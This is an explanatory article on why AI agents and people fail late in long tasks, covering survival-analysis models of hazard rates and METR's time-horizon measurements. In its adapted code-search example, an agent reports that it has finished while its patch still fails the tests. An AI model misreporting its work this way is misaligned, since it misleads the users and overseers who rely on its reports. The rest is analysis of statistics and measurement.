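# Late failure in long tasks: AI agents and people compared

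## What a long task is and what it means to fail late

Late failure is the tendency of an AI agent or a person to complete much of a long task but not finish it. It matters a lot in software, where one broken feature can make nine working ones useless. Researchers call it "long-horizon" failure, but they use both "long" and "late" loosely, so two studies that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

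Suppose a client asks an agent for a command-line program that searches Python files. The user supplies a folder and a list of exact strings and regular expressions (patterns that describe text character by character) to look for, and the program prints every match with its line and column. The agent writes a working program that reads each file as text and searches it for each item on the list. The client then asks for support for JavaScript and C++ files, later for Go, Rust and Java, and after that for a feature that replaces each match with corrected text. Each time, the agent adds a little code and the program passes every test.

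The fifth request is for structural search. The user types a fragment of code with a blank in it, such as `print($X)`, and the program must find all code with that shape, whatever fills the blank. Since that could be `a` or `f(a, g(b))`, the program has to know where an expression ends, and an ordinary regular expression cannot match brackets nested to any depth. The program therefore needs a parser, which turns code into a tree of its parts, for each of six languages. The agent's existing program treats all code as plain text. The agent adds a patch that handles simple calls but fails the tests with nested ones, then reports that it has finished.

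This case is adapted from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents a code-search problem with the same ingredients in a different order. In that version, structural search comes third, and Go, Rust and Java come last. The difficulty in both versions is that a design works well until the specification requires structural search, and then it has to be rebuilt.

### Agents, stages and defects

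An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads the result of its last action, picks the next one, and continues until it stops or runs out of budget. It acts through tools such as a shell or an editor. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many jobs for the harness, including deciding what the model sees, where to store state and when a run may stop. Two products built on the same model can therefore fail in different places, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent ends by reporting that it booked a flight, the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

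The *context window* is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), that the model can process in one call. When the record of a run nears this limit, the harness has to drop something or replace older material with a summary, and the latter is called *compaction*. Files on disk take up no room in the window until the agent opens them. Orlanski and colleagues make use of this by having their agents begin each request with their own earlier code but none of the conversation that produced it, so the agents come to that code much as a new employee would.

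A *stage*, also called a round, checkpoint or milestone in benchmarks, is a part of a long task with its own test of success. Each of the client's five requests is a stage. *Cumulative tests* check every requirement still in force, so at the structural-search stage the program must still find plain strings in Python files. If the agent replaces its text reader with a parser that skips any file containing a syntax error, the program will no longer find the plain strings in those files. Breaking something that used to work is called a *regression*, and tests of the newest feature alone would miss this one.

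Failures on cumulative tests are easy to misread because one mistake can cause several of them. A mistake at the second request that nobody repairs can fail that stage and all three after it. Orlanski and colleagues report a separate score without the old tests, partly to deal with this.

A *hidden defect* is an error already made that no check has yet exposed. Say the search program counts columns in bytes when it should count characters. It is wrong from the first day, but the two counts agree on plain English text, so the error doesn't show until a test file has an accented letter to the left of a match.

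The plain-text design is not an error under the stricter test in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), although it looks like a hidden defect after the fifth request. Under that test, a step is an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leaves the task with no path to success. The design did commit the agent, but the client had asked only for text search, and a rewrite was still possible at every later point. The verdict might well change if the opening request had mentioned that structural search was coming. The patch at the end is a better candidate for the first mistake, because by then the agent knew what the client wanted and built something that could not deliver it.

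### Five ways for a task to be long

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists several quantities that are called "long horizon". They often rise together in tasks collected from real work, so people come to treat them as one.

The most obvious measure of a task's length is the number of steps, but the number an agent takes is a poor guide to the number the task needs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones under a price limit takes eight by the paper's count. An agent that spends fifty actions on a simple job because it keeps getting one part wrong has not done a long task. Without this distinction the argument is circular, because failing makes a run longer and the longer run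 then seems to explain the failure. The drawback is that someone has to know the ideal route, and nobody does for a large software project.

One can instead count the stages that someone can check separately. This is easier, but the number depends partly on how the work was divided. If the client had asked for all six languages in one message, the same program would have had fewer stages.

Depth of dependence is different from the amount of work. Peng and colleagues compare a hundred unrelated renames with a migration that changes a database schema, then the storage code, then the programming interface, then the client that calls it. The renames are more work, but each part of the migration depends on the one before, so a wrong schema spoils everything built on it. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, make a similar but finer-grained distinction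 for tasks in a computer terminal. They define "depth" as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before it can choose its commands for the next. If the agent could write a single script that branches on the possible outcomes, the dependence adds no depth. They estimate depth by telling the agent how many turns it may take and looking for the smallest limit at which the task still succeeds.

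A task can also be long in its visible history, meaning how much of what has already happened is in front of the model when it chooses its next action. This depends on the harness as much as on the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a task with very many decisions can keep a short context if the harness summarizes aggressively enough, at some risk to correctness. A task with few decisions can likewise have a long context. Answering one question about a thousand-page file, which *You don't need long context* (2026) calls a long-input task, may take a single step.

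Newspapers quote the length of a task in human working time. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon gives a manager a rough sense of what to delegate. It is much less help in explaining a failure, because two tasks that each take a programmer a day can differ in every other respect. One may be a series of renames with a test after each, while the other is work on the migration, with no useful test until the end.

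### Five senses in which failure comes late

*Accumulated chances.* A longer task offers more opportunities to fail, even if no part of it is harder than any other. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a given kind of repair correctly 80% of the time. If it has to make four independent repairs, it gets all four right in about 41% of runs. In a hundred such runs, about 20 would first go wrong at the first repair, 16 at the second, 13 at the third and 10 at the fourth, because fewer runs get that far without a mistake. In this sense of "late", long tasks fail more often than short ones, but the first failure within a long task comes early more often than late. Evidence for it would be a level *hazard rate* (the chance of failing at the next stage given no failure so far), together with a success rate on the whole task that matches the rate predicted from the separate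 stages.

*Rising risk* is the stronger claim that the hazard rate goes up during a run because of the run itself. The history may have grown long and full of dead ends, or the codebase may have become so tangled that each addition breaks something. Peng and colleagues call this trajectory-induced degradation, and use "context rot" only for the narrower case in which the visible text causes it. A chart of failures by stage cannot establish rising risk, since the later stages may be harder. An experiment would support the claim if it gave the same agent the same piece of work early in some runs and late in others, and the agent failed more often when the work came late. If clearing the history or replacing the agent's code with a correct version removes the extra failures, that also helps locate their cause.

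Sometimes the agent made the mistake long before anyone saw it, as with the miscounted columns. This is *delayed exposure*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from the engineering of dependable systems: a fault is a possible cause, an error is the wrong state it leaves behind, and a failure is the point at which the system breaks its specification. Days can pass between the fault and the failure. Long chains of dependent steps make this worse because more work gets built on the error before it surfaces. To support a claim of delayed exposure, someone has to go back through the record and find the step where the error entered. With software, it is often easier to run the late test on a saved copy of the early program. If the requirement already applied then and the old copy fails too, the defect was already there.

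*Survival* concerns which runs last long enough to fail late. A run that fails at the first request can't fail at the fifth. If one agent has a 50% chance of completing each of five requests and another has a 95% chance, the weaker agent loses half its runs at the first request, while the stronger one spreads its few failures almost evenly across all five. The stronger agent's failures come later on average, so anyone who looked only at them might conclude that it has a particular weakness at the end of tasks, when it is in fact more reliable at every stage. The supporting observation is that first failures move later as agents improve, while the late stages are no harder for the strong agent than for the weak one when both start from a *reference state*, in which someone else has completed all the earlier stages correctly. Survival can also mislead in the opposite direction. If an analyst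 pools many agents and tasks, the runs still going at the end come mostly from strong agents and easy tasks, so the risk of failure can seem to drop over time even when it hasn't dropped for any agent on any task.

That leaves *hard endings*, which come in two kinds. In one, the difficult work comes at the end, as structural search does in the client's list. In the other, the work is no harder but the only strict check comes last. Peng and colleagues observe that the same refactoring (a reorganization of code that should leave its behavior unchanged) can be easy when a failing test points to the problem and difficult when the agent gets no feedback until final integration. Huang and colleagues deliberately end their tasks with a step that affects everything at once, such as relocating all the system's data, and then recheck the results of every earlier segment. Evidence for the first kind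 would be that a fresh agent, given correct work to build on, also fails at the last stage. To test for the second, one would run the strict check after every stage. If failures that used to cluster at the end now appear throughout, they seemed late only because the strict check came last.

A single failed run can fit several of these at once. Wang, Bai and colleagues make the same point about their own categories of failure, noting that in one run an agent may lose track of a constraint, act on a false assumption and compound an earlier mistake. The code-search run had five chances to fail. The agent reached the fifth request because it was good enough to pass the first four, and the fifth was the hardest. The run may also count as delayed exposure, depending on how strictly "error" is defined. But rising risk is a claim about rates, so no single run can show it or rule it out.

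These senses of failing late can also be hard to tell apart. If an agent leaves a small hidden defect at every stage and later tests expose them, the failure rate will climb from stage to stage just as it would under rising risk. The natural way to separate the two is to give the agent correct code before the last stage and see whether the failure goes away, but the result can depend on which correct code it gets. In the code-search case, a plain-text program and a program with a parser both pass every test up to the fourth request, so either could be the reference state. An agent that starts from the parser version has most of the fifth request already done, while one that starts from the plain-text version is in the same position as the original agent.

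## How success should fall as a task gets longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, and that alone makes it finish long tasks less often than short ones. Before looking for a special cause of late failure, it helps to know how steeply success would decline without one, and when in a run failures would occur.

Most of the models below are versions of one formula. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at step t. If failure is final, a run survives n steps only by getting past every one of them, so the share of runs that survive is

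S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

This is the chain rule of probability and requires no assumptions about agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues point out that h(t) is an average over the runs that have lasted until step t, so it can change because the runs themselves change or because the weaker ones have dropped out.

### Independent steps

The simplest assumption is that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that one failure ruins the task. The success rate on n steps is then p^n, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 69-step task about half the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for n and find that the longest task the agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the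 length of task that the agent finishes half the time from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, where progress seems to have levelled off, and this is the illusion in the title. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because they find that real models' step accuracy varies and that the models correct some of their mistakes.

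Critics of language models have used the same formula to argue that long outputs are hopeless, because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of a flawless 100-token answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. The objection applies to steps too. If a 100-step task has five decisions that each fail 10% of the time and 95 routine steps that each fail once in 10,000 tries, it succeeds about 58% of the time. Averaging the error rate over all the steps would predict 36% success for a task twice as long, but if the extra 100 steps are all routine, success stays at about 58%.

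The continuous version replaces p with a constant hazard rate λ per unit of time, and survival becomes S(t) = exp(−λt). The two forms give the same curve. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that a failure chance of ε per step corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − ε), so 1% per step is a rate of 1.005%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this curve for agents by analogy with radioactive decay. The agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, with t measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The predicted success rate is the same whether an hour of work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third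 as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

If the hazard is constant, a run that has survived three hours is as likely to survive the next hour as it was to survive the first. Failures still cluster near the start, as with the four repairs. On a task as long as the half-life, 59% of the failures happen in the first half. On a task four times as long, 80% do, with 26% in the first tenth and only 2% in the last tenth. On tasks much shorter than the half-life, failures are spread almost evenly. So if an agent's first mistakes cluster at the end of a long task, independent steps of equal difficulty can't be the explanation.

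### Hazards that rise or fall

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. It adds one parameter, κ:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

The hazard rate is now κλ(λt)^(κ−1). When κ = 1, it is the constant λ of the previous model. When κ is below 1, it falls over time, as in a batch of machines whose defective units break in the first week. When κ is above 1, it rises over time, as it does for tires as they wear. At κ = 2, it doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles.

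To compare the shapes fairly, fix the 50% horizon at one hour. The formula then reduces to S(t) = 2^(−t^κ), with t in hours.

| κ | Hazard over time | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Share of failures on a one-hour task that come in the first half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | falls fast | 74% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.6 | falls | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| 1 | constant | 93% | 6% | 59% |
| 2 | rises | 99% | under 0.01% | 32% |

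The value 0.37 comes from fits to people and 0.6 from fits to agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord took these fits as reason to give up the constant hazard. For the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones, so it is neither better nor worse in itself. The formula shouldn't be taken literally at the extremes, though. With κ = 0.37, the task that the agent completes 99% of the time would take a person about 0.04 seconds, compared with 52 seconds when κ = 1.

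The shape of the curve also changes how much a lower hazard lengthens an agent's horizons. Dividing the hazard by some factor at every moment stretches every horizon by the same factor only if the hazard is constant, though Ord says in the web version of the half-life essay that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. With κ = 0.6, halving the hazard throughout makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, because an agent that gets past its old horizon faces a lower hazard beyond it.

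The last column of the table describes what happens within a single task, but the data behind such fits usually show how often an agent completes different tasks of different lengths. The hazard in those data may fall even if no individual task gets safer as it goes on.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark carry a 10% chance of failure at every step and the other half carry 1%. The pooled hazard, meaning the chance of failure per step across all surviving runs, is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, 12% of the runs on hard tasks and 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going. Hard tasks now make up only 13% of the surviving runs, so the pooled hazard has dropped to about 2.2%, even though the hazard of each task hasn't changed. After 50 steps the pooled hazard is 1.1%, and it keeps approaching the lower of the two rates, which *A stochastic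 evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives as the general rule for such mixtures.

*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing this idea in 1963. The effect is strong enough to hide a rising hazard. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) explains why: the pooled hazard is an average of the component hazards, weighted by each component's share of the survivors, and these weights keep changing. If the two hazards in the example rise steadily by half over the first 20 steps, from 10% to 15% and from 1% to 1.5%, the pooled hazard still falls from 5.5% to about 2.6%.

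Mixing also makes the product rule inaccurate when it is applied to the average step success rate. In the original example, that average is 94.5%, so the rule gives 0.945^20, or 32%, for 20 steps, but the true success rate is 47%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying stage success rates within each task before averaging over tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a pass rate of 33.0%, but the model passed 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. This explanation fits the arithmetic poorly. In the product model, the task has already failed at the first error, so later errors make no difference. If success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, the pass rate should be higher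 than the product. A shortfall suggests that the later work was harder, or that earlier stages passed with unnoticed damage. The long tasks may also never have been equivalent to four short ones.

Ord raised the mixing problem in a footnote to the original half-life paper, and Zhao (2026) works out its extent in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR, the research organization that popularized time horizons, fits agents' results with a log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the 50% horizon. A collection of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly this curve whenever β is 1 or less, and can likewise produce any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that κ within the tasks is 0.6 or higher, so the hazard within a task could be falling, level or rising. Zhao assumes that tasks differ by a constant multiplier on their hazard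 and that the spread of multipliers is the same for short and long tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, but these results follow quickly from older statistical theorems and do not depend on any agent data.

### Mistakes that take time to show

So far we have assumed that a mistake is discovered as soon as it happens. But the miscounted columns in the code-search program could go unnoticed for months.

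Say defects arise at a rate of 0.02 a step, the same at every step, and that once a defect exists something exposes it at a rate of 0.05 a step. On average the first defect takes 50 steps to arise and another 20 to show. The hazard of visible failure is 0.05 multiplied by the share of apparently healthy runs that already contain a defect. This share is zero at the start, about 15% at step 10 and 39% at step 100. The hazard therefore climbs from about 0.7% at step 10 to 1.9% at step 100, while the agent goes on making mistakes at exactly the same rate. With a for the rate at which defects arise and b for the rate of exposure, the formula is

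h(t) = ab(e^(−at) − e^(−bt)) / (be^(−at) − ae^(−bt))

For the first defect, the hazard rises and then levels off at the lower of the two rates, here 2%. Letting further defects arise alongside the first barely changes the hazard, which becomes 0.8% at step 10 and 2.0% at step 100. If the visible hazard kept climbing well past the rate at which mistakes enter, there would have to be some other explanation.

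The exposure rate depends at least as much on the tests as on the agent. If the only check is a strict test at step 100, the visible hazard is zero for the first 99 steps and about 86% at the last. In real runs, a fault can take a long time to show. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In its annotations, the fault behind the failure typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of another 67% of the run later.

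### Requirements that get in each other's way

In a growing program, each new requirement must be compatible with all the earlier ones. Two requirements conflict if the code for one breaks the other, as with the parser that skips files containing syntax errors. If each pair conflicts with probability 1%, independently of the other pairs, then the probability that n requirements have no conflicts is 0.99^(n(n−1)/2). That is 64% for ten requirements (45 pairs), 15% for twenty (190 pairs) and about 1% for thirty (435 pairs).

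Unlike with hidden defects, the risk here truly rises. The tenth requirement must be compatible with nine others and has an 8.6% chance of failing. That chance is 17% for the twentieth requirement and 25% for the thirtieth. The hazard grows almost in proportion to the number of requirements already in place, much like a Weibull curve with κ = 2, and can keep rising until failure is certain. Failures therefore shift later, and in a project with twenty requirements, 57% of the first conflicts appear among the last ten.

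This can happen even if the agent works as well as it did at the start, with no fatigue or distraction and a clean context, because the job has changed. Adding one more feature is a different task when 29 features are already in place than when there are none.

The model's weak point is its assumption that any requirement can conflict with any other. Good design exists largely to prevent such conflicts. If the thirty requirements are divided among six modules of five, with no conflicts across modules, only 60 pairs can conflict, and the chance that all thirty requirements hold at once rises from 1% to 55%. If the project grows by adding modules of the same size, success declines at a roughly constant rate per module, and the hazard no longer rises in the long run. Whether late requirements are dangerous therefore depends a lot on how well the agent organized the code early on.

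### Recovery

All of this assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose instead that an agent fails 10% of its steps on the first try, but has a perfect test for each step and can try each one up to three times. If the tries are independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.1%. Over 100 steps, retrying raises the chance of success from 0.003% to 90%, even though the agent's first attempts are no better. If the test misses one error in ten, even unlimited tries raise the chance of success only to 33%, because undetected errors still compound.

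Wang and colleagues describe recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than data from an agent, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3% at each step, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5%. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and only about half of those survivors are clean. If contaminated runs recover with probability 25% at each step, about 60% of runs survive, nearly all of them clean. A contaminated run is then five times as likely to recover as to fail, so only one contamination in six is fatal, and the long-run hazard settles at around 0.5% a step. The 3% contamination rate alone implies that about 5% of runs get through 100 steps without a mistake, which could be mistaken for the success rate.

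The chain can have many more states. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) sort the steps in agents' logs into clusters, such as planning or reading a tool's result. They then count how often runs move from each cluster to another, to success or to failure. Retries become loops in the chain. They tested the method on controlled traces and left raw logs from coding benchmarks to future work.

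A fixed recovery rate is also a simplification. Wang and colleagues cite figures for GPT-4 working in a harness called SWE-agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next attempt harder, or the edits that failed once may have been the hard ones, which would be the mixture problem on a smaller scale.

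### Choices with no way out

Some early choices prevent recovery because nothing appears to be wrong. In constraint search, a program assigns values one at a time subject to rules. Computer scientists say the program has reached a dead end when it has broken no rules so far but cannot assign the remaining values without breaking one.

A puzzle on a four-by-four chessboard shows how an early mistake can cause a later failure. The player must place four queens, one per row from the top down, so that no two share a column or a diagonal. The player chooses at random among the legal squares in the next row and never takes a queen back. If the first queen goes on one of the two middle squares, every later move is forced and the puzzle is solved. If it goes in a corner, the puzzle can't be solved, but the second row still has two legal squares. With one of them the player gets stuck in the third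 row, and with the other in the fourth.

Half of all games are lost on the first move, and no later move loses a game that the player could still have won. But the failures only become visible later. The hazard, which is the share of games still going that fail in a given row, is 0% in the first two rows, 25% in the third and 33% in the fourth. Anyone who judged the player by these rates would blame fatigue or difficulty at the end.

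Unlike a hidden defect, a dead end can't be revealed by any test of the finished part. The queen in the corner attacks no other queen. To find the problem, the player has to look ahead or be willing to go back, and going back one row at a time can waste a lot of effort when the mistake is in the first row. On a larger board, the player may try a vast number of arrangements in the later rows before moving the first queen.

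Software rarely has dead ends this strict, since an agent can always throw the program away and start again. But if the agent has a limited number of steps, an early choice can become irreversible as they run out. Suppose replacing the search program's plain-text design with a parser takes 20 steps. At step 50 of 100, the agent still has time to do this, but at step 85 it has only 15 steps left and the task will fail.

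### What data could tell the models apart

Success rates by task length are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can't show on their own whether a falling hazard reflects a decline within each task or the mix of easy and hard tasks. Running each task more than once can distinguish the two, by an argument from Zhao. If the hazard within a task is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the hazard falls within a task, the first hour is riskier than the second, so two successful one-hour runs are as likely as one successful run of a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours. The comparison still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at each length.

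For a curve with β = 0.8, two runs of a task that an agent completes half the time will both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard within tasks falls (a shape of 0.8), 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises (a shape of 2). The single-run curve is the same in all three cases. The method assumes that runs of a task are independent, so a server fault that spoils both runs would make a constant hazard look like a rising one. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which nobody can check with tasks of fixed length. Zhao therefore recommends cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

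With records of each step, one can estimate the hazard at step t more directly, as the share of runs still going at that step that fail there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents in 20-step episodes, where the event is the agent's first decision to make a claim that ends the episode. Its statistical model gives each step its own baseline risk, so the data determine the shape of the hazard. The model includes runs that reach step 20 without the event as runs that lasted at least that long. To keep the mixture of tasks from affecting the estimate, one has to calculate it separately for each task, which takes many runs of each.

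A hazard that rises even within one task could come from hidden defects, conflicts, dead ends or an agent that is actually getting worse. Running the late tests on saved copies of the program can show whether hidden defects are the cause. If defects in requirements already in force entered at a steady 2% a step, only their discovery was late. To test for conflicts, researchers can add the same requirement to correct programs that already meet 10 or 20 others, using a fresh agent for each attempt. The pairwise model predicts that about 10% of attempts will fail with 10 existing requirements and about 18% with 20. Moving the new requirement into its own module should remove most of that difference.

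To find a dead end, the experimenter restarts many runs from each saved copy and looks for the point where the success rate collapses. On the chessboard, the collapse comes right after the first move into a corner. In a software task, the experimenter should also repeat the restarts with a larger budget. If success returns, the early choice could be undone but took more work than the original budget allowed. The experimenter can measure the recovery rate directly by planting a known error in a clean run, counting the steps until the agent finds it, and checking whether the repair holds.

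## People and agents on the same timed tasks

Most claims about how agents' success falls with task length rest on data from METR. It pays skilled people to do timed software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and publishes the results, so other researchers can fit their own curves. In those fits, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, and it falls more steeply for people than for agents. This doesn't rule out late failure, because the data can't show when in a run an agent fails.

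### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are software tasks from a collection called HCAST that take a person one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. A program scores every answer.

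METR measures a task's length by hiring contractors to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied the later suite of 228 tasks, where a typical task had about four human attempts and 29% of tasks had no valid human time.

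Each agent then gets several runs at each task, currently six, with a limit on tokens and time. METR turns graded scores into a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Finally, METR fits the log-logistic curve from the previous section and reads off T, the 50% horizon. An agent with a T of two hours and a β of 0.8 should complete about 75% of half-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 21 minutes.

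On the tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Some people would also be much faster than the contractors, who are professionals with about five years' experience on average. The contractors have never seen the project before, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on some of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that rate, a maintainer would need about 7 to 24 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours.

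### Where the horizons stand

The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that the agent usually fails and tasks that it usually completes to locate the 50% point, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

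The original suite was of limited use for testing long tasks. Seven of its long tasks had the same eight-hour rating, and it contained more tasks of under a minute than are needed to test a modern agent.

METR's newest publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated times and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work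 called for judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, rather than a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes such gaps partly to benchmarks favoring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, whereas many of METR's come from timed work. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain if an agent's success depends mainly on how long the task takes a person.

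### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Ord proposed the constant hazard rate in May 2025, working from METR's first results. His exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

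People's success rates didn't fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also warned that the curve pooled people of different ability.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, that lets the hazard rise or fall over time. He updated the analysis in February, after METR released new data, and the findings barely changed. κ was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and was about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but that κ differed from 1 in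 the same direction for every model, and by a statistically significant amount. He also observed that newer models had a lower hazard overall, while κ hardly changed.

METR's published horizons give much the same answer without refitting. Kwa and colleagues found the 80% horizon to be between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, rather than the third that a constant hazard implies. This corresponds to a κ between 0.8 and 0.6. The human figure is also consistent with the published data. If people succeed half the time at an hour and a half and κ is 0.37, they should succeed 22% of the time at 12 hours, in line with what Ord read off the chart.

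The Weibull curve doesn't fit better than METR's log-logistic curve, though. Each fit better for seven models, and an overall comparison slightly favored METR's. The choice of curve doesn't change the direction of the hazard, because the log-logistic hazard also falls throughout when β is 1 or less, and METR's 80% horizons imply a β between about 0.8 and 1. But the choice matters a great deal at high reliability, where Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible starting assumption, but thinks the safer conclusion is that nobody knows the horizons at such high reliability.

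Estimates of κ for a single model are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low, human-like κ. Instead, the fit gave it a κ typical of agents and an overall hazard similar to that of people. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise.

### Longer tasks are not later moments

METR's eight-hour tasks may require skills that none of its one-hour tasks test, but all these fits treat an eight-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for seven more hours. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulator by writing custom code for a graphics processor. An agent that can't write such code is already likely to fail when it starts. Its failure still lowers the success rate for eight-hour tasks on the curve, and a survival model treats this as a risk of failing at some point during the work.

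An agent may fail a long task early. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and judged that the agent had given up too soon in half of them. An older version of GPT-4 gave up too soon in 8 of 31 failed runs, and its most common fault was repeating actions that had already failed. If an agent quits an eight-hour task after ten minutes, METR's chart still counts it as a failure on a long task, so finding out when runs go wrong requires examining the runs themselves.

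METR's task suite also leaves out the long tasks that the simplest version of the half-life model would describe most accurately, those made of independent parts whose success rates can be multiplied. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

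Repeated runs give the strongest evidence that the tasks themselves differ. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length, six runs would produce both successes and failures on 97% of the tasks. METR found such a mixture on only about a third of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on another third and always failed on the rest. For most of these tasks, then, the outcome depended far more on the task than on anything that varied from run to run.

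Differences on this scale can make the pooled hazard fall even when no task gets safer, as in the previous section's benchmark of easy and hard tasks. They also let us roughly apply Zhao's comparison of two runs to real figures. With GPT-5's split, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time, close to the figure for a steeply rising hazard in the earlier example.

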